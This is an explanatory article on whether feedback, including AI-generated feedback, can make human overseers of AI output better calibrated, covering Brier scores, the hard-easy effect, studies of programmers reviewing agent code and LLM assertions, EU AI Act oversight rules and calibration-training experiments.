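# Can AI-generated feedback make human overseers better calibrated?

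## What calibration is and how it is measured

A human overseer checks, approves, grades or monitors what an AI system produces. Overseers may read code before it enters a product, grade a model's answers, or watch an agent (an AI system that takes actions by itself) and decide when to stop it. They rarely have time to verify everything, so they judge how likely each output is to be correct, even if they never write down a probability. Calibration is how closely these probabilities match how often the outputs turn out to be correct. For example, about 80% of the outputs that a well-calibrated overseer rates as 80% likely to be correct turn out to be correct.

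People's confidence often fails to match their accuracy, and psychologists and meteorologists have spent decades measuring the gap and looking for feedback that closes it. Such feedback can now come from a program that scores a person's past judgments, an AI system that grades answers or displays its own probabilities, or a language model that writes coaching notes. Any conclusion about overseers is partly extrapolation, because most of the experiments tested forecasters, intelligence analysts, students and online volunteers. The definitions still apply to overseers, since they require only a stated probability and an eventual outcome.

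### What depends on the overseer's judgment

Researchers sometimes ask people directly for a probability. Participants in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) estimated the chance that a language model's answer was correct. At work, overseers usually leave the estimate unstated and act on it by approving the output, checking it further, or escalating it to someone with more time or knowledge.

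*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives a rule for when an AI agent should act on its own and when it should hand a task to a human. The same arithmetic applies to a human overseer who can approve an output or escalate it to a colleague. Suppose escalating carries a loss of *e*, approving a wrong output carries a loss of *w*, and approving a correct one carries no loss. If an output has probability *p* of being correct, approving it has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*w*, while escalating it always has a loss of *e*. The two are equal at *p* = 1 − *e*/*w*. If approving a wrong output is five times as bad as escalating, the overseer should approve when *p* is above 80% and escalate when it is below.

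The rule works only if the stated probabilities match how often the outputs are right. An overseer who states 90% for outputs that are right 75% of the time will approve all of them, and the average loss will be 1.25 times what it would have been from escalating them. An underconfident overseer wastes effort by escalating outputs that should be approved. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that expected loss rises with the size of a constant bias in either direction.

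Underestimating an AI's error rate can waste more time than overestimating it. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models an overseer who chooses how long to search a draft for a defect. In one example, an existing defect takes an average of five minutes to find and ten to repair, while missing it loses 600 minutes. Checking saves time overall if the AI's error rate is above roughly 0.85%. Suppose the true rate is more than ten times that threshold, but the overseer believes it is a tenth of its actual value. The overseer saves about 12 minutes per task, but the net result is a loss of 33.5 minutes once someone has dealt with the extra errors. Overestimating the error rate tenfold loses only about 7 minutes. These figures assume a particular search curve, which relates search time to the chance of finding a defect, and at most one important defect per draft. But for any search curve,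 an overseer who trusts the AI too much never checks for longer than a calibrated one and lets through at least as many errors.

### Calibration and discrimination

A person can be perfectly calibrated and still make useless predictions. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, borrow an example from Liberman and Tversky in which a doctor gives every unborn child a 50% chance of being a boy. About half of them are boys, so the doctor's calibration is perfect, but the predictions give no information about any particular child. The doctor lacks discrimination, also called resolution, which is the ability to give different probabilities to cases that turn out differently.

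An overseer who knows that a model gets 70% of its answers right can be calibrated by writing 70% beside every answer. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) distinguishes between a language model knowing its average error rate and knowing which of its answers are wrong. If overseers approve answers above a confidence threshold and escalate the rest, someone who always states the same confidence must approve everything or escalate everything.

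Forecasts can also be informative but poorly calibrated. Suppose a second doctor always says either "certainly a boy" or "certainly a girl" and is wrong a quarter of the time with each forecast. That doctor is badly overconfident, but anyone who knew the record could still use the forecasts. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) similarly describes how poor calibration makes users misread a confidence score, while a score with no discrimination gives them no information.

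Overconfidence here means average confidence minus the proportion correct, and a negative value means underconfidence. *The trouble with overconfidence* (2008) describes two other ways psychologists use the word, for ranking oneself too high among other people and for being too certain that one's beliefs are accurate. A person can be overconfident in one of these senses without the others.

### The Brier score, with a worked example

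The usual overall measure is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome over all judgments. The outcome is 1 if the output was correct and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. A stated 90% scores 0.01 when the output is right and 0.81 when it is wrong, while a stated 50% scores 0.25 either way.

Overseers get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. An overseer who believes 75% can expect a score of 0.1875 by stating 75%, and a worse score of 0.21 by stating 90%. Statisticians call a score with this property "proper". Some papers, including *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018), add up the squared errors for "yes" and for "no", which doubles every score for a two-way question.

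On its own the Brier score cannot tell anyone what went wrong. Allan Murphy, a meteorologist, showed in 1973 that it splits into three parts. Group the judgments by stated probability. For group *k*, let *w* be its share of all judgments, *f* the stated probability and *o* the frequency of correct outputs, and let *ō* be the frequency of correct outputs overall. Then

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (f_k - o_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} \; - \; \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (o_k - \bar{o})^2}_{\text{discrimination}} \; + \; \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

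Take an overseer who rates 100 outputs, of which 69 are correct.

| Stated probability | Outputs | Correct | Observed frequency | Squared gap to stated probability | Squared gap to overall 69% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 45 | 75% | 0.0225 | 0.0036 |
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 0 | 0.0081 |

Weighting the squared gaps by 0.6 and 0.4 gives a calibration error of 0.0135 and a discrimination of 0.0054. The uncertainty is 0.69 × 0.31 = 0.2139, so the Brier score is 0.0135 − 0.0054 + 0.2139 = 0.222. Average confidence is 78% and accuracy is 69%. This 9-point overconfidence comes entirely from the outputs given 90% confidence.

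Most of the overseer's 0.222 is uncertainty (0.2139), which depends on the task and which the overseer cannot change. Someone who writes 69% beside every output would score exactly 0.2139, because they have no calibration error and no discrimination. That is better than the overseer's score, even though the overseer was telling outputs apart. If the overseer had said 75% and 60%, the score would have been 0.2085, better than both.

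Whether the small gap between 0.2139 and 0.2085 matters depends on the decision. Suppose an error is as bad as 3.5 escalations, so that an output is worth approving only if the chance it is correct is above a threshold of about 71%. The person who always says 69% escalates all 100 outputs, for a total loss of 100 escalations. The corrected overseer approves the sixty outputs rated 75% and escalates the other forty. The 15 errors among the approved outputs are equivalent to 52.5 escalations, which brings the total loss to 92.5. At a threshold of 80%, both people escalate everything, so the corrected overseer's better discrimination makes no difference. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (Hegeman, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point with two calibrated judges who have identical discrimination scores, one of whom is more useful at a low threshold and the other at a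 high one.

Two other measures are common in work on AI. Expected calibration error uses the plain gap between confidence and accuracy in each group instead of the squared one; in the example it is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09. AUROC measures only discrimination. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines it for AI agents as the share of all pairs of one success and one failure in which the success had the higher confidence. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The overseer in the example reaches 0.58, counting ties as half. Even much higher values leave many errors mixed in with the correct answers. In a simulation in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* with an AUROC of 0.71, cutting a model's error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of its correct answers.

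All of these figures require a fair number of judgments. Analysts have to sort probabilities into groups, and the choice of groups affects the result. Small groups also make people look worse calibrated than they are. *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score* (Ferro and Fricker, 2012) offers a correction because the standard decomposition gives biased estimates. If a perfectly calibrated overseer rates ten outputs at 80%, the expected squared gap between the observed frequency and 80% is 0.8 × 0.2 / 10 = 0.016 from luck alone, which is more than the calibration error of the overconfident overseer above. Hegeman and colleagues say that estimating one person's miscalibration often takes 100 judgments or more.

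### The log-odds correction curve

A calibration graph, with stated probability along the bottom and observed frequency up the side, shows where a person goes wrong, but it is jumpy when the data are thin. Researchers therefore often fit a smooth curve with two parameters. It works on odds. A probability of 90% is odds of 9 to 1, and the log-odds, or logit, is the natural logarithm of that ratio. The curve is a straight line on this scale:

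$$\text{logit}(\text{observed frequency}) = \text{slope} \times \text{logit}(\text{stated probability}) + \text{intercept}$$

With an intercept of zero and a slope of 0.5, the actual odds that an output is correct are the square root of the stated odds. A stated 90% is odds of 9 to 1, and the square root is 3 to 1, or 75%. Similarly, a stated 99% corresponds to about 91% and a stated 10% to 25%, while 50% stays the same. A slope below 1 therefore means that the stated probabilities are too extreme, a slope above 1 means that they are too timid, and a slope of zero means that they carry no information. The intercept measures a general tendency to state probabilities that are too low or too high. If it is positive, correct outputs are more common than the person says across the whole scale.

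For the overseer in the table, the line through both points has a slope of about 0.39 and an intercept of about 0.25. Both are needed, because a slope of 0.5 alone would lower the 60% confidence, which was already accurate, to 55%.

The method works for probabilities from any source. Hegeman and colleagues fit the curve to people's judgments and to an AI's output, and *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) applies it to prices in prediction markets. *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) counts both human experts and machine-learning models as forecasters.

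As long as the slope is positive, the curve never changes the order of a person's judgments, so it can improve calibration but not discrimination. A program could use the curve to correct an overseer's numbers before they reach the approval decision, without the overseer learning anything. Feedback has the more ambitious aim of getting the overseer to say 75% without help.

### The hard-easy effect

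People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. In the classic version of the task, people choose one of two answers and state their confidence, from 50% to 100%. Stone and Opel give rough ranges, with people overconfident when they get 50–70% of answers right, underconfident when they get 80–100% right, and best calibrated in between.

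An overseer's calibration can change just because the AI's accuracy changes, which can mislead anyone evaluating feedback. An overseer who is on average 80% sure that outputs are correct is overconfident by 15 percentage points when the AI is right 65% of the time. If the company installs a better model that is right 85% of the time and the overseer's confidence stays the same, the overseer becomes underconfident by 5 points. If the overseer also took a training course that month, evaluators would probably credit the course for the smaller gap.

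It is unclear how much of the effect is psychological. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, point out that the scale produces some of it. When accuracy is 50% and confidence cannot go below 50%, the only possible error is overconfidence, and when accuracy is 100%, the only possible error is underconfidence. Chance also contributes. In their illustration, four people each have a true accuracy of 75% and state 75% confidence, but on a short test, luck gives two of them 80% and the other two 70%. The first two then look underconfident and the others overconfident, although all four judged their accuracy correctly. When Juslin and colleagues corrected existing data for these two problems, the effect almost disappeared.

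Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, proves that the hard-easy effect must appear whenever average confidence varies less from test to test than accuracy does. This condition holds in nearly all realistic settings, even for a judge who is perfectly calibrated on every item. Merkle concludes that researchers cannot use the effect to tell good judges from bad ones. A drop in overconfidence after feedback is therefore weak evidence by itself, so a study needs a comparison group that judged equally difficult items without the feedback.

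### Kinds of feedback

Outcome feedback shows a person whether a particular judgment was right, for example that an output they approved had a bug. One outcome carries very little information about calibration. Someone who is well calibrated and 90% confident that each output is correct should still be wrong about one time in ten, and only a tally of many judgments can show whether they are wrong more often than that.

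Performance feedback summarizes the person's own record, for instance as a Brier score, a calibration graph, or a sentence such as "when you say 90%, you are right 75% of the time". An overseer who reads that sentence knows to say 75% next time, but has no new way to tell which answers are wrong. Benson and Önkal's *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters* distinguishes three versions of performance feedback, which report on calibration, on resolution, or on covariance, meaning how closely the forecasts move with the outcomes.

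Stone and Opel use the term environmental feedback for information about the thing being judged, such as telling a doctor that high fever goes with pneumonia. An overseer might learn that a certain model tends to invent citations on obscure topics. One would expect environmental feedback to help with discrimination and performance feedback to help with calibration. Stone and Opel tested this prediction with questions on art history.

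Outcome feedback and performance feedback both require someone to know the right answer. A weather forecaster learns it by the next evening, but an overseer may not learn for months, or ever, that an approved output was wrong. Finding out sooner can take as much expert time as the original task. An alternative is to use an AI grader, whose verdict replaces the true answer when the overseer's judgment is scored. The overseer's Brier score then measures agreement with the grader, even where the grader is wrong.

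## How well people judge AI work without special feedback

Programmers checking a coding agent's work can be almost as confident when they have missed a bug as when they have fixed one. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 people with at least basic Python skills, which makes it unusually close to real oversight.

### Programmers checking a coding agent

Each participant did six short programming tasks with an agent that wrote code straight into their file. The code had to pass an automatic check before they could move on, and the researchers told them beforehand that the check covered only basic functionality. The researchers controlled what the agent produced, so that its code was correct in two tasks and had a silent defect in two others, meaning it broke one of the requirements but still passed the check. In the remaining two, the code failed visibly,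 and a comment pointed out the problem. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, or question the agent.

In one task, the code had to total customers' charges and subtract their refunds, but the silent defect made it ignore the refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose the mistake, because the total should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example might not.

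Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. After each task they rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that the final code met every requirement. The rating was 4 or 5 for 34 of the 43 unfixed defects (79%). Some of this is expected, since people who haven't noticed a defect have no particular reason to doubt the code. Comparing misses with fixes is more informative. Average confidence was 4.12 after a miss and 4.30 after a fix in the first three tasks, and 3.94 and 4.22 in the last three. Confidence also didn't follow difficulty closely. Only one of twelve participants fixed the silent defect in the hardest task, while nine of twelve did in the easiest, but average confidence was 4.08 in the hardest task and 4.50 in the easiest.

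These programmers may not have been very overconfident on average. If all their solutions to the other tasks were correct, about 80% of everything they handed in was correct. An average confidence rating of around 4 out of 5 would then be reasonable, assuming they were about as confident on those tasks. But they clearly could not tell good code from bad, and feedback to be less confident would not have helped them do so.

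Participants did some checking beyond the required minimum in 65 of the 71 cases, but they produced evidence that could expose the defect in only 35. In five of those 35, they did not see what the evidence meant. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but the less experienced were not correspondingly less confident. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

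Participants also rated how thoroughly they had checked, and these ratings were more informative than confidence. The ratings averaged 4.14 for fixed defects and 3.49 for missed ones. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. Finding a bug may itself make people feel thorough, so the rating might be less useful as an advance warning. The ratings were also informative only for comparing one person's tasks with each other, because people who generally rated themselves high did not check more than people who rated themselves low.

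### What changed after participants saw their results

The six tasks came in two rounds of three, with one task of each kind per round. Between rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions had done, which is a form of outcome feedback. In the second round, they fixed far more silent defects.

| Silent-defect tasks | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Checked beyond the required minimum | 91.7% | 91.4% |
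| Produced evidence that could expose the defect | 41.7% | 57.1% |
| Recognized the defect from that evidence | 30.6% | 54.3% |
| Fixed the defect | 27.8% | 51.4% |
| Average confidence (1–5) | 4.17 | 4.09 |

The improvement in fixing defects remained statistically significant after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for differences between tasks. Some participants thought the results had changed how they worked. One had expected to pass all three tasks and took the failure as a sign that "there might be a trap in the questions".

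The study cannot show how much of the improvement came from seeing the results, because every participant saw them. By the second round, participants had also practiced with the interface and the agent, and had seen the agent fail. Practice alone might have helped them choose what to check. The three kinds of output also came in the same order in both rounds, so someone who learned that their second solution had failed could have guessed where to look in the second round. Showing the results to a randomly chosen half of the participants would have separated the effect of feedback from these causes.

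Average confidence fell slightly, but the drop was not statistically significant. The gap between confidence and accuracy on these tasks still narrowed, because participants did better work while their confidence stayed about the same. That is a gain for oversight, but it does not mean participants became better at judging whether their work was right. Three results are also too few for anyone to learn much about their own calibration, so the study is only weak evidence for or against feedback.

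Seeing the agent fail may have briefly made participants more alert. They fixed 50% of silent defects (12 of 24) that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 9.1% (1 of 11) when one correct task came in between. A failure may make people suspicious, and a single success may reassure them. However, the 11 cases came from only six people, and overall, participants fixed about two in five silent defects both before and after the visible failure. Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence for a short-lived effect suggestive.

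### Explanations can raise confidence without improving accuracy

Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) found equally flat confidence in a much larger group of programmers. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, they asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions written by language models. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a program's result breaks a stated condition. In principle, a reviewer could check a few assertions instead of reading all of an AI's code, but this works only if the reviewer can recognize a bad assertion.

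The programmers were right about 74% of the correct assertions, but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their average confidence was about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, whether they were right or wrong. The most extreme example was a program meant to list the items that two lists share. 92% of participants recognized its correct assertion, but only 10% spotted the incorrect one, which failed when a list contained duplicates.

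Programmers took 123 seconds on average to catch an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds to wrongly accept one. Kaufman and colleagues also listened to ten other programmers think aloud. These programmers often used counterexamples to confirm an error they already suspected, which is close to confirmation bias. Programmers are therefore likely to skip counterexamples, the most useful test, when an incorrect assertion looks fine at first.

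About half of the assertions were wrong, which is probably a much higher share than overseers of current models usually see. The same confidence might therefore be less excessive in practice.

Some assertions came with an AI-written comment explaining them. Even accurate comments did not significantly improve the programmers' judgments. Comments that left out part of what the assertion checked raised average confidence from 3.99 without a comment to 4.25. Accuracy was 54% with these incomplete comments and 63% without any. Kaufman and colleagues treat this difference in accuracy as anecdotal, but found that incomplete comments led to significantly worse judgments than accurate ones.

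More elaborate explanations can have a similar effect. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people checking a web-browsing agent's answers to questions. One question was how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. In six runs in an early study, the agent could not find the child's ticket price and estimated it instead, and only three of the six participants noticed. In a second study, people who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

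The researchers then built an interface to make errors easier to find. It listed the task's requirements, with a green check mark beside each one the agent had recorded as complete. It also listed the agent's assumptions and linked both lists to the evidence. Twelve employees of a large technology company each judged eight finished answers, half of them wrong. They used the new interface for four answers and a simpler display of the agent's full log for the other four.

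Accuracy was 72.9% with the log and 77.1% with the new interface, a difference of two verdicts out of 48. Participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, a count calculated from the published averages. The new interface reduced the time needed to correctly reject a wrong answer from 271 seconds to 230.

The new interface may have made participants' confidence less useful. With the log, average confidence was 3.64 out of 7 among participants who accepted a wrong answer and 5.05 among those who accepted a right one. With the new interface, the averages were 4.82 for wrong answers and 4.71 for right ones, so confidence no longer distinguished between them. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the check marks contributed, because the interface showed one even where the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as complete. The increase in confidence in accepted wrong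 answers is uncertain because there were so few participants, and its 95% confidence interval runs from almost no effect to a very large one.

A larger experiment, *Explaining Too Much*, supports the general pattern. In it, 559 people solved logic problems with an AI's help. Adding a summary of the AI's reasoning to its answer increased their trust but did not improve their scores.

### Confidence in one's own work and confidence in the AI

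These experiments measured different kinds of confidence. Dissanayake and colleagues asked participants how confident they were in the finished code, which the agent wrote and the participant could change. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked participants how confident they were in their own verdict. Someone who is 90% sure an AI's answer is wrong is very confident in that verdict, but gives the answer only a 10% chance of being right.

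In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 people in the United States 20 logical reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test. Participants had to send at least one message about each problem to ChatGPT, which was running GPT-4o. Afterwards they estimated how many problems they had solved, how many they would have solved without AI, and how many the AI would have solved alone.

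| Problems solved, out of 20 | Actual average | Participants' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Participant using the AI | 12.98 | 16.50 |
| AI alone | 13.65 | 17.74 |
| Participant without the AI | 9.45 (a separate group) | 11.61 |

The AI appears to have helped, since participants scored about 3.5 points higher than an earlier group of 3,543 people who had worked without it. They overestimated their scores by about 3.5 points. Their confidence in individual answers, on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged 82.5 when they were right and 77.0 when they were wrong. The average AUROC was 0.62, so confidence separated right answers from wrong ones only a little better than chance.

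Much of this overconfidence may have been overconfidence in the AI, whose score participants overestimated by about 4 points. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a summary of the research, reports that most users rarely sent more than one message per question, and often copied in the problem and accepted the answer. Anyone who works this way gets roughly the AI's score, so if they overrate the AI, they will overrate themselves too.

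Fernandes and colleagues report the same pattern of results in a second study of 452 people, which included a group working without AI and paid participants extra for assessing themselves accurately. This suggests that people were not simply careless with their estimates. In the first study, people who reported more technical knowledge of AI were slightly worse at estimating their scores, with a correlation of 0.21.

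The size of the overestimate depends on the AI's accuracy, as with the hard-easy effect. If people still expected 16 or 17 correct answers with a newer model that solved nearly all of these problems, they would be underconfident.

The right feedback depends on which belief is wrong. Overseers who overrate the AI may need to know how often it makes mistakes on this kind of task, while those who overrate their own checking need to see how many errors they have missed. A general instruction to be less confident could backfire. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, describes a survey of 319 knowledge workers by Lee and colleagues. Workers who trusted AI more reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own abilities put more effort into evaluating its output. The survey cannot show cause and effect, but it is a reason to be careful with feedback that lowers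 overseers' confidence in themselves. However, Koch also cites an experiment with 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, in which participants who overrated their own competence tended to ignore AI advice that they should have accepted.

### What EU law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or as safety components of medical devices, to design them so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret their output correctly, and override or stop them. The design must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. Under Article 26, organizations that use these systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a standard for calibration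 or requires anyone to measure how many errors an overseer misses.

People may leave errors in AI work even when they know it could be wrong. The programmers in the coding-agent study knew that passing the check did not prove the code correct, but they still left 43 of 71 silent defects unfixed. That warning was about the limits of the check, and the researchers did not test a warning about automation bias itself.

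These duties do not apply yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), an amendment postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, as in hiring or credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

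## Automatic scores from a person's own record

A program can measure an overseer's calibration without using any AI. It needs only the overseer's past probabilities and the outcomes, and it works in five steps:

1. Before learning the answer, the overseer states the probability that each output is correct.
2. Someone establishes whether each output really was correct, and the program records a 1 or a 0.
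3. The program groups judgments with similar probabilities and finds the share of correct outputs in each group.
4. It calculates a Brier score and an overall overconfidence figure, and draws a calibration graph.
5. The overseer sees the gap between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies, and adjusts later judgments.

Most of the effort goes into establishing the correct answers, and careless sampling biases the score. An organization might check only the outputs that an overseer escalated, because those have already gone to an expert. The record would then leave out every approved output, including the bad ones that an overconfident overseer let through. Checking a random sample of all outputs avoids this bias, provided the checkers get the answers right.

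*Calibration Assessment and Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Events* (Guthrie and Franck, 2023) describes a tension between calibration and boldness, which is how far predictions are from the overall frequency of the event. Overly cautious predictions can score well on calibration, so the program should also report discrimination or the Brier score.

### How many judgments a personal score needs

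Scores from short records depend mostly on luck. Suppose a calibrated overseer makes ten judgments at 90% confidence. The standard error of the hit rate, meaning the typical distance between the observed rate and the true one, is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 10), or about 9.5 percentage points. This overseer has a 26% chance of getting eight or fewer right and appearing overconfident. If an overseer's 90% judgments are really right only 75% of the time, there is still a 24% chance that nine or ten of them will be right and the overseer will appear calibrated.

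With 100 judgments at 90%, the standard error falls to 3 points. If the program flags anyone with 82 or fewer correct, it will wrongly flag the calibrated overseer about 1% of the time and miss the overconfident one about 4% of the time. These error rates are low enough to act on, and 100 judgments is consistent with Hegeman and colleagues' estimate of how many are needed.

Even 100 judgments may be too few, because an overseer's judgments are split among confidence levels. If they are spread evenly over five levels, only 20 are at 90%, and the measured accuracy at that level has a standard error of 6.7 points. Overall overconfidence, which is average confidence minus accuracy, is easier to measure because it uses every judgment. For an overseer with 78% average confidence and 69% accuracy, its standard error is about 4.6 points after 100 judgments, so the 9-point gap is only just distinguishable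 from luck. After 20 judgments, the standard error is about 10 points, which is larger than the gap. If an expert needs half an hour to check each output, checking 100 takes 50 hours.

Very accurate models make the problem worse. Suppose an overseer gives each of 100 outputs a 99% chance of being correct, but each has a 3% chance of being wrong. Errors are three times as likely as the overseer thinks, yet there is about a 19% chance that the sample will contain at most one error, when one error is what a calibrated overseer would expect.

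These calculations also assume that the judgments are independent. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, show that people who don't learn the outcomes as they go can expect to be calibrated on a set of interchangeable events only if they regard the events as independent. AI errors can cluster, as when a coding agent misreads a specification and repeats the mistake in several files. If an overseer gives a 90% rating to each output in ten batches of ten, and correctness within a batch has a correlation of 0.2, the 100 judgments contain about as much information as 36 independent ones, and the standard error rises from 3 points to 5. Kadane and Lichtenstein also suggest that efforts to train people to be calibrated may be misplaced.

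### Scores that a researcher explains in person

*Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) is the best-known evidence in favor of training. In each of 11 sessions, participants answered 200 two-choice general-knowledge questions and stated their confidence in each answer. After each session they received a calibration graph and measures such as their Brier score and overconfidence, and discussed the results for five to ten minutes. Nobody told them which of their answers were right, so they could not improve by memorizing facts.

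Participants' calibration improved considerably, and almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions showed the same pattern. The benefit carried over modestly to several related tasks, but not to two others. About a third of the participants seemed to need no training.

*How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (1980) reports that the two researchers retested some of these people either three to six months or a year later. The participants answered 500 questions, mostly about which of two places had more people. The researchers compared them with untrained people hired through a state employment office and with eight experts on probability judgment, including Lichtenstein and Fischhoff.

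| | Untrained (12 people) | Trained (15) | Experts (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68.4% | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| Overconfidence, in points | +5.7 | −2.9 | −6.8 |
| Calibration error | 0.0118 | 0.0055 | 0.0100 |
| Answers given with 100% confidence | 22.4% | 9.6% | 7.7% |
| Accuracy of those answers | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Rise in confidence per point of accuracy, from hard to easy questions | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

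The trained group had about half the calibration error of the untrained group, which suggests that the effect of the training lasted. However, the comparison was not randomized, and the trained group may have done better just because the test's difficulty happened to suit it. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff estimated that this group would be best calibrated on questions it got right 63% of the time, and it got 67% right on this test, the same as in the last round of training.

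The bottom row of the table shows how much confidence rose as questions got easier. A person whose confidence rose as much as their accuracy would score 1. The trained group scored 0.30, so its average confidence rose by only about 3 points when its accuracy rose by 10. Trained participants had learned to state lower confidence in general, but they were no better than untrained people at adjusting it to the difficulty of the question.

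All eight experts were underconfident, and their calibration error was statistically indistinguishable from that of the untrained group. They had read the research on overconfidence, and Lichtenstein and Fischhoff suspect that they overcorrected for it. A general warning can help people adjust their confidence in the right direction, but they can learn how much to adjust it only from their own record.

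### Feedback on the person and information about the task

An experiment by Benson and Önkal, which Stone and Opel describe, supports the expectation that feedback on people's own record does not change their discrimination. Among participants forecasting football games, those who received feedback on their calibration became better calibrated, mainly because they became less overconfident, but their discrimination did not change. Participants who received feedback on their discrimination did not improve on any measure. People can't tell from a low discrimination score alone which mistakes they made.

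Stone and Opel then compared the two kinds of help on a single task. They showed 84 students 100 slides of artworks and asked for the probability that each came from the later of two periods. Half of the slides were hard and half were easy. The students then split into three groups:

- 29 students saw a calibration graph of their own answers, and a researcher spent two to five minutes with each of them explaining it, with an emphasis on avoiding extreme probabilities where appropriate. They could keep the graph during the next test.
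- 30 students heard a half-hour lecture on the art of each period.
- 25 students did an unrelated task.

All of them then judged 100 new slides. The table shows results before and after training.

| | Own calibration graph | Art history lecture | No training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard slides: overconfidence, in points | 18.8 → 10.6 | 17.6 → 18.4 | 18.8 → 16.8 |
| Hard slides: discrimination (higher is better) | 0.048 → 0.039 | 0.054 → 0.092 | 0.055 → 0.056 |
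| Hard slides: accuracy | 56% → 58% | 57% → 71% | 58% → 60% |
| Hard slides: Brier score (lower is better) | 0.293 → 0.259 | 0.287 → 0.233 | 0.286 → 0.273 |
| Easy slides: overconfidence, in points | 4.2 → −2.2 | 4.1 → 11.2 | 4.9 → 2.3 |

The graph reduced overconfidence and the lecture improved discrimination, but neither did both. The lecture increased overconfidence on the easy slides, where accuracy rose by 7 points and confidence by 14. Stone and Opel suggest that the lecture presented the features of each period as firm rules, so students thought they had learned more than they had. Similarly, overseers briefed on a model's typical mistakes would probably catch more errors, but they might also become too sure that they had caught them all.

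If an organization could offer only one kind of training, these results would slightly favor the lecture. It produced the best Brier score on the hard slides, and it was the only training whose improvement was significantly larger than the untrained group's. The calibration graph's advantage, its effect on overconfidence, was only just significant on the hard slides (p = 0.05) and not significant on the easy ones (p = 0.21).

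Students who saw their graphs improved mainly by avoiding the ends of the scale. The other groups chose 0% and 100% more often than any other answers, and were often wrong when they did. The graph group rarely used either, and rated most slides between 30% and 70%. For an overseer, this change matters only if it moves some outputs across the threshold for approval. An overseer who approves everything above 80% would still approve an output after lowering its rating from 100% to 85%.

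Stone and Opel found one exception to the rule that personal feedback does not change discrimination. Sharp, Cutler and Penrod reported in 1988 that it improved discrimination but not calibration. Their participants wrote their own answers and could leave questions blank, which left few judgments per person to analyze. Stone and Opel think the feedback may have led people to use more of the probability scale, which can raise a discrimination score without any gain in skill.

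### Scores without a trainer

Having a researcher meet with every overseer is expensive, so it would help if software could give the feedback alone. *Automated calibration training for forecasters* (Stone, Luu and colleagues, 2023) tested automated individual feedback in two experiments. People forecast baseball games in one, and in the other they judged whether players in a modified game of blackjack would "bust" (go over the card limit). The feedback made people less confident than those who had no training. In the blackjack experiment, it also made them less overconfident and better calibrated overall. Lower confidence is therefore the more reliable result, and it improves calibration only if people were too confident to begin with.

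A short course in an app produced a similar result. *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* (Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, 2023) reports a forecasting tournament on American college football in which 153 business students each made 52 forecasts over 11 weeks. The more challenging version of the training took less than half an hour. It reduced overconfidence and improved calibration and Brier scores, all modestly. The training was generic, so the benefit carried over to a different subject. The evidence comes from a matching analysis, which compares people with similar characteristics. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call their result only a proof of concept.

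The largest test, reported in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration* (Martin and Mandel, 2025), consisted of two experiments with 610 and 871 participants. Participants chose which of two urban areas had more people and stated how confident they were. One group received no feedback. A second group learned after each question whether their answer was right, and saw their percentage correct after each block of questions. A third group also received a score for every answer and, after each block, a figure for their overall over- or underconfidence. Neither kind of feedback improved calibration.

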